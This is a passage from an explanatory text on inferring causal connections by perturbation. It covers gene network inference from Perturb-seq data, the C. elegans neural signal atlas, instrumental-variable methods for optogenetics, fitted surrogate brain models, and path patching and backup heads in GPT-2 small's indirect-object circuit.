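These are averages over only five simulated datasets, so the order of the top four is uncertain. Sprengel and Velten also gave AVICI, mean difference and GRNBoost2 an advantage by using the cut-off that produced each method's best score, which requires knowing the true network. GIES and DCDI determine the number of connections themselves. GRNBoost2 came last despite this advantage, which supports the theory that interventions help under good conditions.

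GIES fell to 0.30 on networks of 40 genes with a few highly connected hubs, and it failed to finish on such networks with more than 80 genes. DCDI exceeded its limit of 48 hours and 40 GB of graphics memory with more than 50 genes. To be competitive, AVICI and DCDI needed about 2,800 cells with 10 genes and about 4,400 with 40.

Sprengel and Velten then added counting errors and extra zeros to imitate sequencing. On 10 genes, GIES became the best method, with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.92, while AVICI and DCDI got much worse. On 40 genes with noise, mean difference did best. Versions of DCDI for zeros or counts did somewhat better than the standard one, but still did worse than the best methods.

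The real data came from the same melanoma experiment that Sethuraman and Fekri used. Researchers had targeted 248 genes, and 221 passed quality control. Sprengel and Velten first selected 40 genes with many cells and high activity, which should have favoured the methods, but the inferred networks still had little in common. Sprengel and Velten measured overlap as the number of connections in both networks divided by the number in either. The highest overlap was 28%, between two versions of DCDI, which means that two networks of 100 connections each would share about 44. With all 221 genes, the highest overlap was 4.8%, or about 9 shared connections out of 100.

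A shortage of cells can't be the whole explanation. The data average 160 cells per perturbed gene, or about 6,400 for 40 genes, which is more than AVICI and DCDI needed in the simulations. Noise probably contributed, along with feedback loops, which the simulated networks didn't have.

Mean difference generally scored highest on measures based on how strongly genes responded, but those measures favour it, for the reason shown in the ring example. None of the networks overlapped much with CollecTRI, a database of known gene regulation, but the database isn't specific to melanoma. The clearest success was around STAT1, a well-studied gene involved in immune responses. Most methods correctly placed a group of immune genes downstream of it, though GIES and GRNBoost2 put some of them upstream. The networks differ too much for all of them to be accurate, though agreement wouldn't have proved them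 right either, since methods can share a bias.

### Reading direct effects from a fitted model

A method from 2026 allows for loops, nonlinear effects and excess zeros together. Lorch, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling*, describe each gene's activity as rising or falling at a rate that depends on the other genes, with random fluctuations added:

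dx = f(x) dt + σ dW

Here x is the activity of all the genes, f is a neural network that computes the rates of change, and σ dW is the random part. A perturbation alters f, and the cell settles into a new equilibrium. Another part of the model converts activity into RNA counts and allows for undetected RNA. Lorch and colleagues assume that the cells had roughly settled by the time of measurement, which is doubtful for genes that follow the cell cycle.

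Since f is hard to interpret, they summarise it with a matrix of direct effects, A. For each perturbation, they calculate the initial change in the rates, before any gene has moved, and the settled response. If V contains the initial changes and L the settled responses, with a column for each perturbation, then

A = −V L⁻¹

(When L has no exact inverse, they use an approximate one.) The formula gives the right answer for the ring. If we push each variable by 1, V is the identity matrix I and L is the matrix T of settled responses to pushes. Then A = −T⁻¹ = B − I, which combines the direct effects in B with a −1 on the diagonal for each variable's tendency to return to rest. But Perturb-seq doesn't measure V. Lorch and colleagues calculate it from the fitted network, which is a model of the cell, so A describes the cell only if that model is accurate.

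The model was trained on 1,000 genes in K562 cells. Among its 50 strongest predicted direct effects, perturbing the first gene significantly changed the second in 33 cases (66%), compared with 14% of pairs overall. This checks that the predictions are consistent with the measured responses, but not that the effects are direct, since an indirect effect would also produce a response. A list of the largest measured responses would pass the same check almost by definition. In a harder test, the perturbations of some genes were left out of training. The model's 25 strongest predictions for those genes were still about 2.7 times as likely as an average pair to show a response.

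The model also did well at predicting the effects of perturbing two genes together. In two datasets, it was more accurate than most other methods for roughly 80% or more of the pairs. Its advantage was clearest when a combination had unexpected effects. When two genes had redundant effects, or one masked the other, adding the effects of the single perturbations worked just as well.

### Several genes at once

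Combining perturbations also reduces the number of samples needed. Suppose that only 5 of 1,000 genes affect whether a cell survives. Testing each gene separately takes 1,000 samples, but with random combinations the number grows roughly as 5 × log(1,000), or about 35 times a constant. An algorithm then searches for the smallest set of effects that explains the results. Yao and colleagues extend this idea from a single outcome to the activity of thousands of genes, which works if perturbations act on a modest number of groups of genes whose activity rises and falls together.

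Yao and colleagues tested their method on 598 genes in human immune cells responding to a bacterial molecule. In one design, each cell received 2.5 guides on average. In the other, each cell usually received one guide, but several cells could share a droplet, so sequencing measured their combined RNA. Yao and colleagues report that both designs were about as accurate as the corresponding conventional experiments. The first cost about a third as much, and the second about an eighth.

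Putting several guides in one cell relies on the extra assumption that their effects add up on a logarithmic scale, so that two perturbations that each halve a gene's activity together reduce it to a quarter. Departures from this rule are genetic interactions, and with enough cells the analyst can estimate them too. Putting several cells in one droplet can't reveal interactions, because each gene is still perturbed in a different cell.

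Both designs recover the total effects of perturbations, so finding the direct connections still requires a method such as inspre. They also perturb far fewer genes per cell than the binary-code designs, which would clamp about half of the 598 genes at once and would probably kill the cell.

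## A worm's neurons stimulated one at a time, and fitted models perturbed in place of a brain

The nervous system of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long with some 300 neurons, has a complete wiring diagram, which the genes of a human cell lack. Biologists published the first map of its synapses, or connectome, in 1986. The map shows which neurons touch and how many synapses they share, but often not how strongly one neuron acts on another or whether the effect is excitatory or inhibitory. It is therefore ground truth for the physical connections but only a rough guide to the signals they carry.

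Randi, Sharma and colleagues set out to measure those signals in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They bred a strain in which every neuron contains one protein that activates it under a laser and another that glows more brightly when the neuron's calcium level rises, a sign of activity. Coloured markers let them identify the neurons.

### One neuron every 30 seconds

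Each worm lay under the microscope for up to 40 minutes, immobilised but awake. Every 30 seconds, software picked a neuron, mostly at random, and aimed the laser at it for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds while a camera recorded the others. That allows at most 80 stimulations per worm, and the head has 188 neurons, so Randi and colleagues combined the results from 113 animals. The combined data cover 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. The researchers observed some pairs only once and others up to 59 times.

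The laser pulse pushes the neuron's activity while leaving its usual inputs in place. Randi and colleagues counted a trial only if the targeted neuron responded. They also checked whether the laser hit other neurons. When they moved the spot 4 micrometres above or below a neuron, that neuron did not respond, and neither did most close neighbours of targeted neurons.

The added genes slowed the worms to 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. The atlas therefore describes sluggish animals that were also being held still, and their signals may differ from those of a healthy worm looking for food.

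### Connected, non-connected and undecided

Neurons fluctuate without any stimulation, so a rise after the pulse is not enough to show that the pulse caused it. For each pair, Randi and colleagues compared the second neuron's responses with its activity in control recordings made with the laser off. They judged 1,310 pairs (6%) to be connected. Their threshold allows about 5% of these, or some 65 pairs, to be false positives.

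A pair that fails this test may still be connected, because the experimenters may have observed it only once or its response may have been inconsistent. They therefore ran a separate equivalence test, and called a pair "non-connected" only if its responses were reliably close to the control activity, meaning within 1.2 standard deviations. A pair with a flat response every time could pass this second test if they observed it 30 times, but would probably fail both tests if they observed it only once.

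A large fraction of the pairs passed neither test and remain undecided. Most of the gene networks in the previous section have no "undecided" category, so a missing arrow in them can mean either "no effect" or "not enough data". Randi and colleagues acknowledge that the limit of 1.2 standard deviations is arbitrary, and "non-connected" means that any effect is small, not necessarily zero.

Among the connected pairs, 11% were inhibitory. This is probably an underestimate, because a neuron that is already quiet has little activity to lose.

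### Why a response is a total effect

A response reflects every path from the stimulated neuron to the responding one. Pairs of neurons that share a synapse were more likely to be connected in the atlas, and the likelihood fell as the shortest route through the wiring diagram grew longer. But the connected pairs were on average 2.1 steps apart, so a typical connection in the atlas is not a direct synapse. Randi and colleagues treated two neurons as directly joined if any of four worms' wiring diagrams showed even one synapse between them. A stricter rule could only lengthen the routes.

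The matrix inversion that solved the three-variable ring could in principle turn these total effects into direct ones, but a third of the entries are missing and the rest are noisy. Randi and colleagues say the calculation might need cleaner measurements than theirs. They also consider total effects more useful for their purpose of learning how activity in one part of the network drives activity in another. Two neurons may share a weak, slow synapse and still influence each other quickly and strongly by other routes.

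The same stimulation could produce a large response in one trial and none in the next, and sometimes the sign changed. Randi and colleagues suggest that the worm's internal state, its recent history and differences between individuals all contribute to this variation. Effects in the simulated microprocessor also varied from moment to moment.

### A poor match with the wiring diagram

Many pairs of neurons that share a synapse were non-connected. That doesn't contradict the wiring diagram, because a synapse may be weak or act only in certain states. A fair comparison has to predict total effects from the wiring. Randi and colleagues used an established simulation of the worm's nervous system, with connection strengths based on the number of synapses, signs inferred from gene activity, and common assumptions about timing. They injected current into one simulated neuron at a time and recorded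 the peak response of every other neuron.

Pairs with large predicted responses did tend to have larger measured ones. Across all pairs, however, the fit was so poor that R² was below zero. R² compares a model's squared errors with those from guessing the average every time:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

Suppose three pairs respond with strengths 1, 2 and 3, and the simulation predicts 3, 0 and 0. The simulation and the measurements use different units, so the analyst may multiply all the predictions by one number. The best multiplier is 1/3, which gives 1, 0 and 0. The squared errors add up to 0 + 4 + 9 = 13, while guessing the mean, 2, every time gives 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. R² is then 1 − 13/2 = −5.5.

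The simulation's assumed connection strengths and signs were an obvious possible cause of the mismatch, so Randi and colleagues fitted both to the measurements, allowing only connections in the wiring diagram. The match improved but remained poor.

The measured responses also predicted which neurons rise and fall together in unstimulated worms better than the simulation did, and much better than raw synapse counts. This is a useful check because the recordings of unstimulated activity came from different worms, which lacked the light-sensitive protein.

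### Signals that bypass the synapses

Neurons also release molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with a matching receptor. Many of these are neuropeptides, short protein fragments that neurons release from packets called dense-core vesicles. A worm with a defective *unc-31* gene has trouble releasing them. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 such mutants. Any connections that depend on these packets should be weaker or absent in the mutants.

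The mutants had a smaller share of connected pairs, and their responses matched the wiring diagram somewhat better, though still poorly. The clearest case is RID, a neuron with few and weak outgoing synapses. In worms without the mutation, stimulating RID produced strong responses in three types of neuron (URX, ADL and AWB), although the simulation had predicted none. In the mutants, these responses were weak or absent. The shortest routes from RID to these neurons take two or three steps and rely on single synapses that appear in only one of the four wiring diagrams. All three types also have receptors for neuropeptides that RID produces.

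Randi and colleagues then looked for pairs that were connected in worms without the mutation and non-connected in the mutants, and found 53. The equivalence test is essential because failing to detect a response in 18 mutants would be weak evidence that the response was gone. The true number of pairs is probably higher, since two neurons that also communicate through synapses would keep part of their response. The signals in these pairs were about as fast as the others, although neuropeptides are better known for slowly adjusting a neuron's excitability.

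However, the mutation affects every neuron for the worm's whole life, so a response from A to B could disappear because of a change in some neuron between them. Randi and colleagues call the 53 pairs candidates. Most of the pairs have a matching neuropeptide and receptor, which makes the explanation more plausible.

### Whether the wiring matters after all

Later studies differ more on how much the wiring explains than on the data. Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Network Architecture of the C. elegans Connectome and Signaling Network*, compared how the two maps are organised overall. Each has a "rich club", a set of unusually well-connected neurons, but the only neurons in both clubs are AVEL and AVER, a pair involved in crawling backwards. The maps' clusters of neurons also differ, although *How a neural network's signaling relates to its structure*, a 2026 talk from the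 same group, reports that neurons in the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, form a distinct cluster in both. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* reports that the atlas's clusters also don't match the groups of neurons that synchronise in a simulation based on the wiring, though the two sets of neurons differ too much for a direct comparison.

Matthew Creamer and colleagues trained a model on part of the atlas, allowed it to use only connections in the wiring diagram, and tested it on the remaining responses. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* reports that the model captured responses even between neurons that share no synapse. Models with a scrambled wiring diagram, or with no wiring restriction, performed poorly. The 2023 simulation may therefore have failed largely because of its simplifications. Andrew Leifer, who led both projects, now thinks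 that most signalling travels through the connections in the wiring diagram.

The scrambled diagram is a good control, but it doesn't show which route a particular signal takes. If RID influences URX through neuropeptides, a model restricted to synapses can still reproduce the response by finding a chain of synapses that happens to fit. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who was not involved, told The Transmitter that people can't see where the causality in the model comes from, and suggested testing the model on circuits that biologists already understand well.

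### When light falls on several neurons

Most laboratories use a simpler light source than Randi and colleagues did, and it activates many neurons at once. If it activates both neuron A and neuron B, A can seem to drive neuron C when only B does. Lepperød and colleagues correct for this with two methods from economics.

An instrumental variable is something that affects the suspected cause and has no other connection to the outcome. The light itself won't do, because it reaches C through B as well as A. Lepperød and colleagues instead use the refractory period, a few milliseconds after a neuron fires during which it cannot fire again. If A happened to fire just before the pulse, the light cannot activate A, but it still activates B. The effect of A on C is then

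(C's firing when A was ready − C's firing when A was refractory) / (A's firing when ready − A's firing when refractory)

Suppose the light makes a ready neuron fire in 60% of trials and never makes a refractory one fire. C fires after 20% of pulses when B is ready and after 8% when B is refractory. The estimated effect of B is (0.20 − 0.08) / 0.6 = 0.2, so a spike in B raises C's chance of firing by an estimated 20 percentage points. C fires after about 20% of pulses whether or not A is refractory, so the estimated effect of A is zero.

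This works only if A's refractory periods are unrelated to everything else that affects C. Brain activity rises and falls in slow waves, and A is more likely to have just fired when the whole network is busy. C is then busier too, as in these invented figures:

| State of A when the pulse arrives | C fires just before the pulse | C fires just after the pulse |
|---|---|---|
| Ready | 5% | 20% |
| Refractory | 8% | 23% |

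The formula now gives (0.20 − 0.23) / 0.6 = −0.05, a false inhibitory connection. Difference-in-differences removes the error by comparing how much C's firing rises. It rises by 15 percentage points in both rows, so the estimate returns to zero. The correction assumes that C's firing would have changed by the same amount in both kinds of trial if A had no effect on it.

Lepperød and colleagues tested the methods on simulated neurons. With three neurons, the instrumental variable alone detected the connection from B to C but gave a slightly negative value for A to C, while the combined method estimated both correctly. They then simulated networks of 200 neurons and stimulated five of them. The combined method distinguished real connections from absent ones better than the standard methods, but its errors grew when a strong shared input drove the neurons together. The same weakness appeared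 in the three-variable ring.

The method's main drawback is the amount of data it needs. Its estimates needed about a million pulses to settle, which would take 14 hours at the simulations' average rate of one pulse every 50 milliseconds. Accuracy also fell as the light reached a larger share of the neurons, so Lepperød and colleagues recommend the method for small or sparsely connected systems, and not for widespread stimulation of the mammalian cortex. The method would be of little use for *C. elegans*, whose neurons generally produce graded responses instead of all-or-nothing spikes.

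Prior knowledge of the wiring can reduce the amount of data needed. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes using light as an instrumental variable to estimate the direct effects between a fly's neurons. In simulations, the estimates converged on the true values, but very slowly, because each neuron has so many possible targets. Initially assuming that neurons with no synapse between them do not directly affect each other made the method orders of magnitude more efficient. Enough data will still correct the estimate if the wiring diagram is wrong somewhere.

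Activating several neurons at once can even be an advantage if the experimenter chooses the groups and varies them. *Rapid learning of neural circuitry from holographic ensemble stimulation* describes experiments that stimulated ten neurons at a time in slices of cortex and used an algorithm to separate their effects, much as Yao and colleagues did with genes. Across 14 experiments and 2,619 candidate neurons, the number of connections found this way agreed closely with the number found by stimulating one neuron at a time (R² of 0.81).

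### A fitted network in place of a brain

Researchers cannot stimulate every region of a healthy person's brain in turn. In 2025, Luo, Peng and colleagues, in *Mapping effective connectivity by virtually perturbing a surrogate brain*, proposed fitting an artificial neural network to a person's recorded brain activity and perturbing the network instead. They call the method Neural Perturbational Inference, and it works as follows:

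1. Take brain scans of a person at rest. Luo and colleagues used functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of activity, from 800 people, and divided each brain into 360 regions.
2. Train a network to predict the activity of every region in the next scan from the three scans before it. Each person gets a separate network.
3. Feed the network's predictions back into it so that it generates activity of its own, and compare this with the recordings. The correlations between regions in the two sets of data matched closely (r = 0.97, averaged over all participants).
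4. Freeze the network. Run it once on recorded activity, and again with the signal of one region raised.
5. Subtract the first prediction from the second. An increase in another region counts as an excitatory connection and a decrease as an inhibitory one.
6. Repeat for every region.

A small push to region i changes the prediction for region j by roughly the size of the push times a slope, which is the rate at which that prediction changes with the input from region i. The matrix of these slopes is called the Jacobian. In a linear network that looks back one scan, the slopes are the fitted weights. If the network predicts B's next value as 0.5 times A's current value, raising A by 1 raises the prediction for B by 0.5. The virtual perturbation therefore makes a complicated network easier to interpret, but it adds no information about the brain beyond what was in the passive recordings.

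Luo and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems, which they could also perturb directly. For an artificial recurrent network, the inferred connections correlated at 0.95 with the true effects. On simulated brain scans with 5 to 10 regions, the method detected the connections almost perfectly and outperformed both Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling, an established technique that fits equations to the data. It also outperformed Granger causality on a simulated brain with 66 regions. Larger networks needed longer recordings.

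These tests show that the method can work when the recordings include every region. The recordings from real brains cover 360 regions, all in the cortex, so they leave out the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that sends signals to most of the cortex. Suppose an unrecorded region switches randomly between −1 and 1 and drives A immediately and B one scan later. A's current value then predicts B's next value perfectly, so a fitted network will learn to copy A into B. Raising A by 1 in the network will then raise B by 1, even though raising A in the brain would not affect B.

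Luo and colleagues also compared their map with real stimulation. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in patients' brains, and a pulse at one site produces measurable responses at others. The team reports that the inferred connections strongly resemble the paths of these responses. This is the most relevant evidence for the method, because a network that had learned only correlations could pass the earlier check on generated activity.

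### When a stand-in model is informative

We can learn about a system by perturbing a stand-in model only if the original would respond to the same perturbation in the same way. When the perturbation clamps a variable, written do(xᵢ = v), the other variables must respond the same way in the model as in the original, for each variable and value the experimenter wants to test. A model can match passive recordings perfectly and still fail this condition, including when it stands in for a language model.

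Imagine two brain areas, A and B, that are always both active or both silent, with each outcome in half of the trials. In one account, an outside input activates A in half of the trials, and B copies A. In the other, each area has its own input, which arrives in 29% of trials, and either input activates both areas because they drive each other. At least one input then arrives with probability 1 − 0.71², or about 50%. Silencing B distinguishes the two accounts:

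| Account | Both active | Both silent | A active when B is silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drives B | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A and B drive each other | 50% | 50% | 29% |

A team in Lausanne and Vienna built more realistic versions of both circuits, each with 500 simulated neurons, and fitted recurrent networks to the circuits' undisturbed activity. They then activated or silenced area B in the circuits and the fitted networks, and compared the responses. In one original circuit, silencing B did not change how often A became active; in the other, it lowered the rate by 3 percentage points. In generic fitted networks, A became active in every trial when B was silenced. Across all the tests, the generic networks' predictions of the change in how often A became active were off by 48.5 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for networks with biological constraints, although the generic networks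 had fitted the undisturbed activity better.

Most of the improvement came from requiring each neuron to either excite all its targets or inhibit all of them, and from restricting inhibitory neurons to connections within their own area. These constraints matter because experimenters usually silence an area by activating its inhibitory neurons. If a fitted network contains inhibitory connections from area B to area A, activating B's inhibitory neurons will also suppress A directly, along a path that doesn't exist in the original. Making the neurons fire in discrete spikes or limiting the number of connections between areas helped less.

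The same team fitted networks to recordings from mice trained to lick a spout after a touch on a whisker. They used 1,500 neurons from six areas and predicted how silencing each area would change how often the mice licked. The constrained network was off by 16 percentage points on average, significantly less than the generic one. It was accurate for three areas but underestimated the importance of the other three.

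This is a warning for Neural Perturbational Inference, which also uses generic networks fitted to passive recordings, but it doesn't refute the method. Silencing a whole area puts a network into states that never occurred in its training data, whereas Luo and colleagues perturb the network and measure the effect only one scan later. A small perturbation keeps the network closer to the states in that data, but it doesn't help with unrecorded regions, and it supports conclusions only about small perturbations.

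A model can also satisfy the condition for some perturbations and fail it for others. In *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, Morrison and Young (2025) simulated 15 neurons that control whether the worm crawls forwards or backwards. They took the possible connections from the wiring diagram and fitted the strengths and signs of the synapses to recordings. The model switches direction much as real worms do. The 15 neurons also receive input from recordings of 112 other neurons, but the model leaves out the connections from the 15 back to those neurons. If we perturb one of the 15 in a real worm, some of the effect can travel out to the other neurons and return, whereas in the model the 112 recordings stay the same.

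Researchers can test the condition by perturbing the original system and comparing its responses with the model's, using perturbations that weren't used to fit the model. Creamer and colleagues did this by holding back part of the worm atlas. According to the review *Connectomes*, researchers have also silenced and activated neurons in a simulation of the whole fly brain and confirmed predictions in living flies. *A hierarchy of time constants and reliable signal propagation* compares a model of the marmoset cortex with an earlier experiment that stimulated one area with light. The peak responses in model and monkey had a correlation of 0.82 without extra tuning, but because only one area was stimulated, the comparison doesn't test most of the model's connections.

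## A circuit in GPT-2 small and the backup components that single ablations missed

Experimenters can study a language model directly, without a stand-in, because they can overwrite any of its activations and run it again. The best-known study of this kind used GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 that has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified which of the model's 144 heads it uses to complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification.

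At the time, Wang and colleagues knew of no larger attempt to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but researchers still try out new methods on this circuit. An AI agent that appears to discover the circuit may be reproducing it from training data, because published descriptions of it are well known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which GPT-5 lists the main groups of heads, though it credits the study to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

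### Mary's score minus John's

The model converts its scores for the possible next tokens, called logits, into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured

logit difference = logit of "Mary" − logit of "John".

If the difference is d, the model assigns "Mary" e^d times the probability of "John". Over 100,000 sentences with varying names, places and objects, the average difference was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1. The right name scored above the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7% accuracy on the same task, probably because "Mary" then has to score above every other token, not just "John".

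The logit difference measures only how much the model favors one name over the other. A head that makes all names more likely raises both logits equally, so it doesn't change the difference. The circuit therefore explains why the model gives Mary a higher logit than John, but not why it predicts a name at all.

### Overwriting a head or a single connection

Activation patching requires a second prompt. Wang and colleagues used the same sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". No name repeats in this "ABC" prompt, so it has no single right answer. The experimenter runs the ABC prompt and saves every activation, then runs the original prompt with one head's output replaced by its saved value. Later layers respond normally, so the change in the logit difference is the head's total effect.

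Path patching measures one connection, from a sending head to a receiver, which can be another head or the final output. It takes four runs:

1. Run the ABC prompt and save every activation.
2. Run the original prompt and save every activation.
3. Run the original prompt again, with the sender at its ABC value and all other heads held at their original values. Record the input that now reaches the receiver.
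4. Run the original prompt once more. Overwrite only the receiver's input with the recorded one, and let everything after it respond.

When the receiver is the final output, the result is close to what Pearl calls a natural direct effect, because the heads in between stay at their untreated values. It isn't quite the same, because the MLP layers recompute in step 3, so "direct" here means only that the effect passes through no other attention head.

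### What to put in a head's place

Both techniques require a replacement value, and each choice relies on a different assumption.

| Replacement | What it preserves | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | nothing | later layers treat zero as "absent" |
| Average over many ABC prompts | whatever is the same in all of them, such as the fact that the head outputs a name | later layers can handle an average that no real prompt produces |
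| Activation from one ABC prompt | whatever the two prompts have in common | the prompts differ only in what the experimenter wants to test |

Wang and colleagues found that replacing a head's output with zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on the head's average output as a constant. They instead removed heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and used single ABC prompts for path patching. They calculated each average within one sentence template, so that a head's activation on a verb, for example, was not averaged with its activation on a noun. They did not average over the original sentences because these all repeat a name, and the average would have preserved that information, which the model needs for the task.

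The comparison prompt can determine which heads seem to matter. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compared ABC prompts with prompts that swap the two names. With ABC prompts, head 5.5 (layer 5, head 5, both counted from zero) had the second-largest effect of all 144 heads. With swapped names, it fell out of the top 26, along with three other heads that, like it, help the model detect a repeated name. A swapped prompt also repeats a name, so the output of these heads presumably changes little.

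### Working back from the answer

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They used path patching to measure each head's direct effect on the output and found that three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, had a large positive effect. At the final word, "to", these heads put most of their attention on "Mary" (0.59 on average) and copy it to the output, so the team called them name movers. To check that they copy names in general, the team calculated what each would output if it attended to one name only. The name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these "negative" name movers stop the model from being overconfident.

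Wang and colleagues then asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". By path patching into the name movers' queries, which help determine where a head attends, they found four more heads. When they corrupted all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John". They named the four S-inhibition heads, with S for the subject, John.

The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the signals by patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Reversing the name signal reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, and reversing the position signal reduced it to −0.99. Reversing both reduced it to −3.16, so John's logit now exceeded Mary's by almost as much as Mary's had originally exceeded John's.

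Another step back led to the heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | "went" | record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 3 | second "John" | find the first "John" |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | find the word that followed the first "John", using the previous token heads' record |
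| S-inhibition | 4 | final "to" | steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | final "to" | copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | final "to" | lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | final "to" | mostly copy names, especially when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as 1.1% of the model, counting each head at each word separately, but it is 18% if whole heads are counted. They checked the MLP layers only roughly. Removing any single MLP layer except the first left performance good, but removing all the later ones together destroyed it. Single ablations would therefore have missed the later layers' importance too.

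If the model picks the name that is not repeated, as the circuit implies, mentioning Mary a second time should make it choose the wrong name more often. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect (0.4%). They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but the result supports the proposed algorithm on sentences that were not used to find it.

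### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues set three tests for the circuit, C. F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model, and F(C) is the average logit difference when everything outside C is replaced by its average value.

A circuit is faithful if its logit difference, F(C), is close to the full model's, F(M). Here |F(M) − F(C)| was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference. But if two components can each do the same job, a circuit that includes only one of them still passes, so this test can't detect that the other is missing.

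Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to damage. For any set K of heads in the circuit,

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. There are too many sets to try them all, so Wang and colleagues removed random sets, then whole groups, and then sets that an algorithm had built up head by head to make the score as large as possible.

They also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads, the negative name movers, and the less clear-cut duplicate token and induction heads. By the counts above, it has 13 heads.

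| Test | 26-head circuit | 13-head circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness gap | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| Incompleteness, random sets and whole groups | small | large |
| Incompleteness, worst sets found | up to 3.09 | similarly large |

The simpler circuit is the more faithful of the two, so faithfulness is a poor guide to whether a circuit is missing parts. The larger circuit does better on the easier completeness tests but still fails the hardest one, where its score of 3.09 is 87% of the full model's logit difference. The sets of heads that produced this failure mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not explain most of these sets.

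Minimality requires every head in the circuit to be useful. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other circuit heads to remove first, so that removing the head as well would change the circuit's performance. All 26 heads passed, but the smallest changes were only about 1% of the original logit difference.

### The backup heads

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by removing all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected it to collapse. When they repeated the path patching with the name movers gone, other heads had taken over. Of these, they kept the eight with the largest direct effects that belonged to no other group, using a cut-off of 2% that they call arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers even in the intact model. Two copy both names equally, one favours John, and one attends to the second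 "John" and lowers its score.

This is self-repair, and it happens within a single forward pass, while the weights stay fixed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured it on a new set of sentences. Removing the name movers reduced the logit difference by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backups' direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

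To test whether the backups' increased contribution keeps the logit difference up, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, tripling the total loss from 0.28 to 0.85. This is good evidence that the backups' response matters, though the further loss is only about half of their extra contribution (1.11). Other components may compensate for the frozen backups.

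Researchers have proposed several causes:

- **Dropout.** GPT-2's training may have randomly switched parts of the network off, which would reward it for having spares. This was the guess of Wang and colleagues, who did not test it.
- **Rescaling.** The network normalises the residual stream before using it. Removing a large output can shrink the stream, and normalisation then magnifies what is left.
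- **Less erasure.** Some components cancel part of what earlier ones wrote. If the earlier output disappears, so does the cancellation.
- **Less suppression.** Some heads lower the score of a word that earlier layers already favour. When those layers stop favouring it, the heads have less to suppress.

After the ablation, both negative name movers opposed "Mary" less, and head 10.7 began to support it, which would be consistent with less suppression. Rescaling doesn't seem to be the main cause of the backups' response, because they kept about 80% of their increase in importance when Gong and colleagues held the normalisation at its original values.

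Gong and colleagues also used self-repair to search for backup heads. For each of the 141 heads other than the name movers, they measured the effect of ablating it in the intact model and again after removing the name movers, then ranked the heads by the increase. This is a systematic version of the double lesions that explained neuron 0 in the game-playing network. The ranking identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they instead removed other trios of heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUROC was 0.40.

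This success is partly built in, because Wang and colleagues had chosen the eight backups by their effect after the same ablation. In the more independent freezing test, freezing the method's own top eight heads caused a loss of 0.90, more than freezing the eight documented ones. The method also requires knowing the primary heads in advance. It was less informative for other groups of heads and another task, where its ranking agreed with the measured repair in 11 of 12 cases but the average correlation was only about 0.12.

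Vaidyanathan and Arbour's team doubts that all eight heads should be called backups. Three of the four that resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) had about the same total effect whether or not the name movers were present, so they seem to do the same work all the time. Head 10.2 is a clearer backup, since its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed. Head 11.2 lowered the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but raised it by 0.24 without the name movers.

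The same paper reports that replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with those from an ABC prompt reduced the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads reduced it by only 3.68. Corrupting only the 118 heads outside the circuit reduced the logit difference by 1.44, so these heads help the model when the circuit is intact. When the circuit is corrupted, they push the model towards "John", and corrupting them too raised the logit difference by about 1.1. No one could have predicted this from a list of each head's separate effect.

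### Corrupting and restoring

So far, each intervention has started from a normal run and corrupted something in it, which is called "noising". "Denoising" starts from a corrupted run and restores one part to its normal value. Logic gates with two inputs show why the direction matters. An ADDER gate adds its inputs, and in a normal run both inputs are 1.

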